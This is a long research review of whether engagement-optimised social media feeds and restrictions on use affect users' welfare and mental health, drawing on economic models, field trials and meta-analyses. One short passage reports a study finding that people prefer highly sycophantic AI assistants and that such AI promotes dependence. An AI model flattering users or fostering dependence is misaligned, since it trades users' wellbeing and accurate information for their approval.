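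Even then, functional MRI would not show that dopamine was responsible. To test that, the researchers could repeat the scanner task with a drug that alters dopamine and with a placebo. If the drug changed both the error signal and what people chose next, that would be good evidence that dopamine contributes to learning from a feed.

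## Does more engagement mean that people are better off?

If people return to a feed sooner after its ranking changes, they may be benefiting more from it. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they choose. Companies rely on it whenever they treat a rise in engagement as proof that a feed has improved.

### The case that it does

People usually know their own tastes better than a researcher or regulator does. They also give up time or money for what they choose, which they don't do when they state an opinion in a survey. And personalisation saves effort, since someone who wants a blue dining chair no longer has to scroll past hundreds of brown ones.

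The clearest evidence of gains comes from online shops. Donnelly and colleagues, in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large experiment in which a retailer showed some shoppers a personalised ranking and others a standard list of bestsellers. The personalised group searched more and bought more. Using a model of search, the researchers estimated that personalisation substantially raised consumer surplus, which is roughly what purchases are worth to shoppers minus what they pay. It did so even though the retailer's algorithm put some weight on profit. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, add that the gains were uneven.

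This estimate still infers what products are worth from what people do while shopping. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports evidence from after the purchase, using a similar two-year experiment with 9 million customers of Wayfair, a furniture retailer that employs Zuber. Customers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a product and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. People decide whether to return a chair after they have used it, so fewer returns suggest that the recommendations were better.

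A free feed has no price to show how much people value it, so economists ask how much people would need to be paid to give up a platform. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) estimates a yearly total by multiplying the average answer for one month by the number of American users, then by 12. The paper warns that this total may be too high. In an earlier experiment, people who were paid to leave Facebook for a month then placed a lower value on future months of use, so the amount people ask for may partly reflect habit.

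### When impulse takes over

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, presents a model of feeds in which the platform aims only to make its users better off but can observe only how long they stay. Any failure in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour rather than from a conflict over advertising revenue. The paper illustrates the problem with a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps, and who may want more or may be hoping that the host won't refill it.

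Each user has a planning side and an impulsive side. The model describes the feed with three numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the planning side.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the planning side wants another.
- p is the chance that an item sets off an impulse to see one more, whatever the plan. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A fourth number, W, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes. A visit begins with items the user wants, each worth v − W on balance. Once the planning side has had enough, the user may still be stuck for a while, losing W on each further item. On average,

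net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The planning side anticipates this and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table shows the results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
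| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 12 |

Two of these feeds keep people for six items, but one gives them a net benefit of 12 and the other gives them nothing. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises until users suddenly quit. Engagement peaks at the point where users gain nothing from coming.

Moreishness can sometimes be good for people, because the items that are hardest to resist may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each rise of 0.1 in p also raises v by 0.2. As p rises from its level in the original feed to 0.5, the net benefit grows from 4 to 5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.88, while engagement rises throughout.

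Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if the feed with the highest engagement is worse for users than another feed the platform could offer, it must be more moreish or hold their interest for longer with items of lower value. For example, someone who wants to know how to pair their earphones is better off with one good video than with five poor ones, though the poor ones take longer to watch. Maximising engagement is almost as good for users as maximising welfare if no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

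The model can also predict the effect of interruptions. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break reminder as an item with little value and little moreishness. Suppose one item in ten in the much more moreish feed becomes a break with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 0.9. Visits then shorten from 6 items to about 4.7, and the net benefit rises from 0 to about 1.1.

These results show what could happen, but the researchers did not measure how moreish any real feed is. They also assume that the planning side is always right, so if someone plans to watch for five minutes and has a wonderful hour, the model counts most of that hour as a loss.

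Some evidence suggests that people carry on with things they don't want. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) define "tolerance" as continuing with an item after realising that it isn't interesting. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents described this as a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. Most recommenders would log the same behaviour as a successful click.

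The researchers then changed a video platform with millions of users so that its models no longer treated such behaviour as ordinary interest. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. A platform can therefore gain by cutting some unwanted viewing, although more return visits do not show that users were better off.

### Habit and self-control

Impulses matter more if giving in today makes giving in tomorrow more likely. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as a self-control problem combined with habit formation. A self-control problem means that people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. Economists define habit formation as any tendency for present use to raise later use. This definition is broader than the psychological one and would also cover an acquired taste for opera.

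The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app that recorded their phone use. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They tested two interventions, assigning each at random.

| | Bonus | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| What people received | $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use, for three weeks | The option of setting daily time limits for each app |
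| Effect while it was available | 56 minutes a day less (39%) | 22 minutes a day less (16%) |
| Further evidence | 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks, then 12 | 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end |

The bonus tested for habit formation. People still used the apps less after the payments stopped, as they would if using them less had weakened the habit. They predicted this effect accurately but barely acted on it. They knew about the bonus three weeks in advance and could have made the later cut easier by starting early, but their early cut was only 12% as large as the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes habit formation fully into account.

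The limits on phone use tested self-control. They were optional, and someone content with their use would have had no reason to set one. Changes took effect only the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately. Participants gave up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. This is good evidence that many people want to use their phones less than they do, and it is stronger than a survey complaint because participants gave up money and access.

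Limits alone cut use by 22 minutes a day. Using less today also leads people to use less later, so the researchers estimate that removing self-control problems altogether would eventually cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade. It also includes web browsing, which is often not social media, and the surveys walked people through setting limits, which probably increased the limits' effect.

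Overuse varied widely between participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same trial, puts it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and over 100 minutes for 13%. The brief also describes the effects on wellbeing as modest. An overall wellbeing index rose by 0.09 standard deviations with the bonus, mainly because people could concentrate better, while happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

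People can overuse a product and still benefit from having it. According to the policy brief, self-control problems cost the average user an estimated $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform are higher, ranging from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. If both sets of figures are right, people would be better off using social media less but much worse off without it.

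The trial did not change anyone's feed, so it can't show how much of the overuse is due to engagement-optimised ranking. People might also overuse a chronological feed, or a phone with no feeds on it.

### Collective traps

The large surplus estimates come from asking people how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform that everyone else keeps using. That amount includes compensation for being left out. Suppose a world without a certain app is worth 0 to Ana. Once all her friends use it, joining is worth −10 to her and staying off it is worth −30. She joins, and would need to be paid 20 to leave. A standard survey would record that she values the app at 20, although she would be 10 better off if it did not exist.

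Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money students would need, or would pay, to deactivate an app for four weeks in different circumstances. Some answers could lead to a real offer, so students had a reason to answer honestly. The table shows the average value users placed on keeping the app, as reported in a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

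| What the other students in the study do | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | $55 | $47 |
| Also receive an offer to deactivate | $39 | $37 |
| All deactivate together | −$24 | −$6 |

The last row shows that the average user would pay to have the app switched off for everyone, including themselves. When the researchers added students who did not use the apps, the averages fell to −$43 for TikTok and −$9 for Instagram. Non-users can't be harmed by their own scrolling, so their answers support the idea that other people's use makes them worse off. Among users who wished an app did not exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

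The two ways of measuring the trap don't agree very well. In the payment task, 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on the app, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Some people may like the idea of a month off with their friends without wanting to lose an app for good. That could explain the TikTok figures, but the Instagram ones differ in the other direction.

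The results may also be specific to students, who share a campus and probably feel left out more easily than older users. Some of the researchers founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the findings. Still, only 5% of respondents wanted a world without Maps, the comparison app, so the students were not objecting to technology in general.

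A recommender could strengthen such a trap by favouring posts and notifications that people would regret missing. Engagement would rise because staying away had become worse, even if the feed were no better. Bursztyn and colleagues raise this as a possibility, but their experiment did not vary how posts were ranked.

### Attraction to toxic posts

Someone may hate seeing an insulting post but be unable to resist reading the replies. If so, showing them more insults will increase their engagement and make them less satisfied with the feed.

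In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the first half of this claim. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension on their computers. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them. It hid text if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call it toxic, which removed about 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

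| Outcome | Change when the extension hid toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Overall engagement | −0.054 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (9%) |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −27% |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −6% |
| Time on other, related websites | +1.8 minutes a day (22%) |

Toxic posts therefore kept people on the platforms, though the overall effect was small. When these posts were hidden, people mostly seem to have moved to other sites, such as Reddit, instead of leaving their computers. Some of the fall in use could be due to having less to read, since the control group saw every post. But in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, which hid nothing, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra by doing so.

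The second half of the claim has less support. The researchers asked the survey participants how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts in future. There were signs that people wanted more money for a hateful post than for a neutral one, as one would expect if they disliked it. The amounts did not differ significantly between a post full of swearing and the clean version, and people found the post with swearing more entertaining.

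A second trial casts more doubt on the claim. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension for six weeks with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Part of the control group had a matching share of posts hidden at random. Hiding abusive posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect.

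Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives, so hiding them also hides what friends and political allies are arguing about. In line with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised by topic.

The result needs to be replicated, because it comes from one fairly small trial and loneliness may not explain it. However, the symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the intervention ended, and the effect was similar during and outside an election campaign. If the extension also reduced engagement, as it did in the first trial, then engagement and wellbeing fell together, as revealed preference would predict. Apparent curiosity about something unpleasant may have been an effort to keep up with other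 people.

Recommendations also affect people other than the viewer. In the first trial, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic ones themselves, and average toxicity fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This benefits everyone who would have received the abuse, but no measure of the viewer's own welfare includes that benefit.

### Can people say what they want?

Behaviour can mislead, so a platform could ask people directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter that asked users about tweets selected by its engagement-based ranking and tweets from a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political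 tweets that the ranking selected for them.

According to the same study, if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed would contain less anger and hostility, but it might also show people more posts they agree with. A platform that adopted this ranking could therefore please its users while leaving them less informed about opposing views.

Another option is to ask people what they would ideally choose, rather than what appeals to them at the moment. In the Digital Addiction trial, the researchers encouraged participants to base their limits on their ideal screen time. At the start, about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and another 42% did not want to change it. Both the bonus and the limits brought people's actual use closer to their ideal.

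Defenders of engagement reply that such answers are biased too, because people may say they want less gossip and screen time only because it sounds better, then go on enjoying both. This is a reasonable worry when people only state a preference, but it is less convincing when they pay for limits and keep them for weeks. Without any intervention, participants in the trial also predicted their own behaviour fairly well, underestimating their future use by only about 4%.

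People can also sincerely prefer something that is bad for them, which is a harder problem. Huys and Orben say that companies design AI assistants, too, to maximise use. Citing a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, they report that people prefer assistants that are far more sycophantic than a person would normally be. According to the paper's title, such AI also "promotes dependence". An assistant trained on users' ratings would have much the same problem as a feed trained on clicks, even though its users had been asked what they liked.

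Allcott and colleagues propose a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it anyway, and engaging if they would be happy to have more of it in future. Both kinds raise time spent, so a platform would have to let people choose whether to have a feature in order to find out which kind it had built.

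Choosing in advance only helps if people know how a feature affects them. In the second toxicity trial, people who had a filter hiding toxic posts were no more likely than the control group to report that their experience of social media had changed. Their symptoms had become worse, but they would have had little reason to switch the filter off. The researchers found the harm only because they had a control group and measured mental health separately from what people clicked on or said they wanted.

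## What happens to wellbeing when people use social media less?

The most direct way to test whether social media harms its users is to ask a random group to stop using it, then compare their wellbeing with that of people who carry on. Researchers have run dozens of these trials, mostly with American or European adults. People who stop usually report feeling a little better, but estimates of how much better differ more than tenfold.

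### Leaving Facebook, Instagram or the mobile internet

The largest trials, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), took place before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on that platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for one week, so the trials measure the effect of five extra weeks away.

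On a typical day during those five weeks, 15 to 20% of the six-week group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for the people who went back to using it. Because the offer cut Facebook use by about 87%, a gap of 0.052 standard deviations between the groups would imply an effect of 0.052/0.87 = 0.060 standard deviations for someone who stayed off completely.

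Leaving Facebook had an estimated effect of 0.060 on an index of how often people had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks. The estimate for Instagram was 0.041, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

An effect of 0.060 standard deviations would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions, such as courses of therapy or mindfulness, improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook did.

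These figures come from an unusual group. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, which excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to stop using the platform. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, although the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

Two of the lead researchers had run a similar trial before the 2018 midterm elections. About 1,600 people took part, and the treatment group left Facebook for four weeks. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they continued to use Facebook less afterwards. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

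A trial of blocking internet access on phones reported a much larger effect. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to install an app that did this for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online with other devices. In the group that had the block first, average phone use fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day, then rose to 265 after the block ended. Depression symptoms improved by 0.56 standard deviations, which the researchers describe as more than the average effect of antidepressants.

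The 0.56 is on a different scale from the Facebook result. It is the average change divided by how much the changes vary between people, whereas the usual measure divides the average change by how much symptoms vary between people. For example, 0.56 would be about 0.35 on the usual scale if people's symptoms before and after the block correlated at 0.8.

Compliance was also much lower. According to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, only 57% of participants installed the app and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks. Ferdinand notes in a summary of the trial that people who kept the block for at least ten days started with better mental health and attention than the others. The findings may therefore not apply to people who would struggle to comply.

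Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes: wellbeing, mental health and attention. That is only slightly more than the 87.5% we would expect by chance if each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others.

*Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a broader test, a two-week trial with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries.

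### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Results from smaller trials vary widely. Allcott and colleagues compare their results with seven earlier trials of at least a week, in which the effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.47. Meta-analyses also disagree, although pooling many trials should give steadier estimates.

The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and concluded that they undermine the claim that using social media less would help adolescents. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant benefit. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) and a 2026 preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, both found a significant benefit. The table's figures for Ferguson and for Burnell and colleagues come from Haidt and Rausch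 (2026), *Social media is harming adolescents*.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | What people did | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | Cut down or quit | 0.09 on a combined outcome (not significant) |
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 | Quit completely | Nothing significant for positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | Cut down or quit | Depression 0.19, anxiety 0.28, wellbeing 0.22 |
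| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | Cut down or quit for at least a day | Depression 0.22, anxiety 0.19, wellbeing 0.36 |

The results of Ferguson and of Burnell and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. Ferguson's 95% interval runs from −0.018 to 0.197, which includes both zero and the effect of 0.19 that Burnell and colleagues found for depression.

The choice of studies also matters. Lemahieu and colleagues excluded trials in which people only reduced their use and trials with minors. They also excluded a trial of people who had raised symptoms and felt that social media was harming them, although such people may have the most to gain.

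Some of the disagreement may come from how long people abstained. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025), a reanalysis of Ferguson's data, found that longer trials improved mental health by 0.156 standard deviations. According to Haidt and Rausch, trials shorter than a week worsened it by 0.175. But long and short trials differ in other ways, and Lemahieu and colleagues found no link between duration and effect. One trial isolated the effect of duration by randomly assigning people to between one and four weeks off. It found no effect on daily wellbeing or loneliness even at four weeks, though with only 130 participants it could have missed a modest benefit.

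Haidt and Rausch also argue that broad measures of wellbeing hide benefits for anxiety and depression. Counting only those symptoms raises the effect in Ferguson's data to 0.22. However, the 2026 preprint found its largest effect on wellbeing, so this can't be the whole explanation. The preprint's wellbeing estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.63.

The more favourable meta-analyses also can't include the 2020 election trials, because 31,282 people completed those trials and the meta-analyses total only 5,544 and 7,160 participants. The studies they pool average about 170 to 200 people each, and published effects from studies this small tend to be exaggerated. But the difference in results could also be real, because most trials in the preprint studied people of college age, while the election trials had adults of all ages stop using one platform.

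### Withdrawal, substitutes and expectations

People may feel worse just after quitting social media because of withdrawal, or because they miss their friends or have nothing to do on the bus. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* compares quitting with giving up a drug, where the first week is unpleasant even if the person benefits later. Withdrawal usually involves craving, but *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* found mixed effects on mood and no increase in people's desire to use the sites.

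The effect of quitting also depends on what people do instead. Allcott and colleagues logged app use for about a quarter of their participants. Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. The trials therefore partly compare one feed with another, and could understate the benefit of giving up feeds altogether.

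In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) limited students to 10 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat combined. The students switched to instant messaging, spent as long on their devices as before, and showed no significant change in wellbeing. If social media harms people mainly by taking time from sleep or exercise, a trial that leaves total device time unchanged would not detect the harm.

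Participants also know whether they have quit. Someone who has read that social media causes depression may expect to feel better after quitting and report that they do. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* points out that comparing them with people who carry on as usual does not remove this effect, because the control group has no similar reason to expect an improvement. That study gave its control group a different activity instead. Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by having everyone quit for at least a week, but people still knew whether their break was long or short.

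Participants' expectations may also have influenced the results of an experiment that Meta ran in 2020. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents that Haidt and Rausch quote from a lawsuit. Meta dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company and called off further work, although the possible bias was a reason to run a better trial.

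### Who benefits most?

Even if the average effect is close to zero, some people could benefit greatly while others are harmed. In the 2020 trials, leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the effect in any other group. Leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 most. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the differences among the four Instagram groups were not quite statistically significant.

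It is less clear whether heavy users gain more. The 2026 preprint found larger effects on anxiety in trials whose participants used social media more, but Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users, or between people who started out in better and worse moods. Haidt and Rausch describe a trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25. Those who cut down to an hour a day for three weeks had less depression and anxiety than the control group, and slept better.

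The effects of social media use might also depend on how people respond to reward. *Cognitive phenotypes of risk and resilience* followed adolescents over time and measured how strongly they preferred immediate rewards to later ones. As their social media use rose, those with a stronger preference had larger falls in behavioural activation (engagement in everyday activities). But the preference made no difference for the other mental health outcomes, and it was unrelated to compulsive internet use.

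### The dispute over adolescents

Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Researchers disagree about whether social media caused much of this rise, and about whether it harms adolescents now.

Haidt and Rausch distinguish whether social media is unsafe for adolescents today from whether it contributed to the earlier decline. They argue that it is unsafe, and that this makes it likely to have contributed substantially to the decline. Part of their case does not depend on trials. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Such advances are serious even if social media does not affect the average user's mood.

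They also argue that small average effects can matter across a population. Their example is a wellbeing scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, where a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, would reduce that share to 5.0%, a fall of roughly a third. An increase of 0.06 standard deviations, the effect Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, would reduce it only to 6.8%, a fall of about a tenth. The calculation assumes that people near the cut-off gain as much as everyone else, and some of those who cross it would feel only slightly better.

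Critics such as Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski find the evidence of harm weak or inconsistent. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski reported only small associations between technology use and adolescent wellbeing, and Przybylski's trials of short breaks found no significant effect on mood. A meta-analysis of 226 studies found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing. Odgers argues that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the same meta-analysis found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety, and that links are stronger among girls and heavy users. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in anxiety, and it doesn't establish whether the anxiety or the social media use came first.

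Other influences, such as a sense of belonging at school, may matter more than social media use. In *World Happiness Report 2026*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) report that for girls in the UK and Ireland, the difference in life satisfaction between those with low and high school belonging was four times as large as the difference between heavy and light social media users. These are also associations, and belonging could itself depend on what happens online.

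Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that trials of quitting can't settle the dispute. Adolescents join social media at an impressionable age and use it for years, alongside almost everyone they know. In a typical trial, one adult leaves for a few weeks while their friends stay. If a teenager has learned to compare herself with others, three weeks away may not undo the habit, and if her friends have stopped meeting in person, her leaving the app won't make them start again. Felton therefore favours trials that randomise whole groups, as some vaccine trials do because vaccinating one person can protect others.

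This objection applies to both sides. If small effects from quitting are poor evidence against harm from mass adoption, Haidt and Rausch can't use them to estimate how much a population would gain if everyone cut down. Quitting alone may be lonely, in which case a collective break would help more, as the students who would pay for one seem to expect. But a collective break would also remove any benefits people get from using social media together.

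Studies of how the technology spread come closer to measuring collective effects. Haidt and Rausch cite research from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived, especially among young women. Broadband brings games, pornography and online shopping as well as social media, so these studies can't isolate the effect of social media. A study of the American rollout from 2000 to 2008 found that wellbeing improved, which the researchers attribute mainly to better local economies.

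The sides may also disagree about how much evidence is needed before acting. Haidt and Rausch want the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable answer wins, because they think making children wait until 16 would do little harm. Someone who thinks many teenagers would lose valuable support might reasonably ask for more proof.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again about three months later (*Early days, early insights*, 2026).

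| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Wellbeing, distress, self-esteem and sleep did not change significantly. This is weak evidence about whether leaving social media helps, because account ownership fell by only 10.3 percentage points. If each child accounting for that fall had gained 0.2 standard deviations of wellbeing, the average would have risen by only about 0.02, too little to detect reliably in a survey of 803 children. The study also had no comparison group, and its first survey took place near the end of the school year.

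Half of the children who still had accounts said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. A separate study in The BMJ also found little evidence of an immediate fall in use, according to BMJ Group. One of the study's researchers says in The Nightly's *Australia’s social media ban ineffective with 85 per cent online* (2026) that a proper evaluation will have to wait until the age checks work.

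People's impressions of the ban vary between surveys. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia social media ban* (2026) reports that most parents and children saw benefits for children's mental health. But in the regulator's survey, 65.4% of children said the law had made no difference to them, 19.9% said it had affected them negatively and 11.5% said it had affected them positively.

### Quitting removes everything at once

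Even if a future trial proved that quitting social media makes people happier, it would not show that engagement-optimised ranking had made them unhappy, because quitting removes more than the ranking. Someone who leaves Instagram also loses the ads, notifications, like counts and friends' holiday photos.

The table gives two imaginary apps and the effect of each part on a user's wellbeing, in points. For simplicity, the effects add up.

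| Part of the app | App 1 | App 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with friends | +3 | +1 |
| Comparison with other people | −1 | −4 |
| Notifications | −1 | −1 |
| Ranking by engagement instead of date | −3 | +2 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Quitting either app would raise wellbeing by 2 points, but switching to a chronological feed would raise it by 3 points on the first app and lower it by 2 on the second. A regulator therefore could not tell from a trial of quitting which change to require. A trial of quitting that found no effect also would not show that the ranking is harmless, because the benefit of contact with friends could offset the harm.

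Facebook opened at one American college after another in 2004 and 2005, and a study of that rollout found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations where it arrived. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed at the time. A ranked feed therefore could not have caused this harm. Measuring the effect of ranking requires a trial in which people stay on the platform and only the ranking changes.

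## What happens when the feed or the interface is changed?

Researchers have changed how posts are ranked on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit while people kept using the platforms. Others have changed alerts, counters and controls without changing the ranking. Most of these trials measured platform use or political views, and only some measured how people felt.

### Showing the newest posts first

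The largest trials took place around the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports trials run with Meta on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, a random group on each platform saw posts in reverse chronological order, and the rest kept the usual ranking.

People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. The published results do not cover wellbeing, so the largest trials of ranking can't show whether it makes people happier or unhappier. The fall in use doesn't show this either, because people may have enjoyed the chronological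 feed less or found it easier to stop using.

In their 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants about life satisfaction. They compared people who switched feeds with people who kept their existing feed.

| Switch | Self-reported engagement | Life dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological to algorithmic | +0.14 standard deviations | +0.033 (p = 0.34) |
| Algorithmic to chronological | −0.06 (p = 0.08) | +0.010 (p = 0.63) |

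For people who gave up the algorithmic feed, the p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.05 standard deviations for the change in life dissatisfaction. The switch is therefore unlikely to have improved average life satisfaction by more than about 0.03 standard deviations. Full compliance would raise that limit only slightly, because about 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed.

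A chronological feed also changes what people read about. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in X's chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, which had more entertainment. If reading the news lowers people's mood, the extra news in a chronological feed could offset, and so hide, a benefit of removing the algorithmic ranking.

### Demoting hostile posts and promoting constructive ones

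Researchers can now rerank a feed without the platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Piccardi and colleagues, describes a browser extension that intercepts the posts X sends to a user's screen. The extension passes them to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them, and then lets the page load as normal.

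In a ten-day experiment in 2024, researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic acts, then showed 1,256 people either more or fewer of them. The change shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of the posts also made people angrier and sadder at the time, but had no significant effect on how often they liked or reposted content. This is fairly direct evidence that ranking can affect passing emotions, but a few minutes of anger may not lower someone's life satisfaction.

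*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X and Reddit. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, while a browser extension gave each of the other groups one of five alternatives. Some of these promoted "bridging" posts, which either show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning or appeal to both political parties.

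The table shows the effect of each ranking on minutes of use per day and, in standard deviations, on an index of people's experiences ("ns" means not significant at the 5% level). Participants typically spent about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook and 3 on X in the browser with the extension.

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging posts | −0.30 (ns) | +0.15 (ns) | −0.025 (ns) |
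| Promote bridging posts, demote toxic ones | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.016 (ns) |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.064 |
| Add posts from reliable news sources | −0.38 | +0.19 (ns) | −0.068 |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties would value | +0.06 (ns) | −0.51 | −0.010 (ns) |

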